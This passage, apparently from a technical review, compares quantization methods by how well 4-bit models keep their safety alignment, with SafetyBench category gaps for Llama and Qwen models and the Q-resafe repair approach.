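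The researchers rounded weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories. Average scores were higher with their method than with OSTQuant, the strongest existing method they tested: 60.1 versus 57.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 49.7 versus 48.9 for Llama 2 7B, and 66.8 versus 66.5 for Qwen2 7B. The next table shows the gap between the best and worst categories for the four models that had explicit safety training.

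| Model | Aligned model before rounding | OSTQuant | Wee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.7 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 14.1 |

The gap narrowed clearly only in Llama 3.1 8B. With about 1,600 questions per category, changes of one or two points could be chance. Part of the narrowing in Llama 3.1 came from privacy and property questions, where the score rose from 50.0 to 58.4, slightly above the unrounded model's 57.8.

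SafetyBench tests whether a model can identify the safe option, not whether it refuses harmful requests. For some categories, it also isn't a good measure of what models learn from alignment. On questions about offensive content, the pretrained Llama 3.1 scored 69.4 and the aligned version scored 56.8, so alignment produced no gain to preserve in that category. Wee and colleagues also report fewer successful harmful requests for Qwen2 7B, but they give a single rate for all types of harm.

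Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, instead repair a model after rounding. They use the original model to help build preference pairs, then apply DPO, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. In their tests with more random sampling, 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B fulfilled from 29.8% to 42.4%. They report that their repair restores safety to about its original level. But they measure safety by an overall attack success rate, so their results don't show whether refusals recovered evenly across categories or mainly in those that were already strong. Critical Weight Protection did narrow gaps, but between languages rather than categories.
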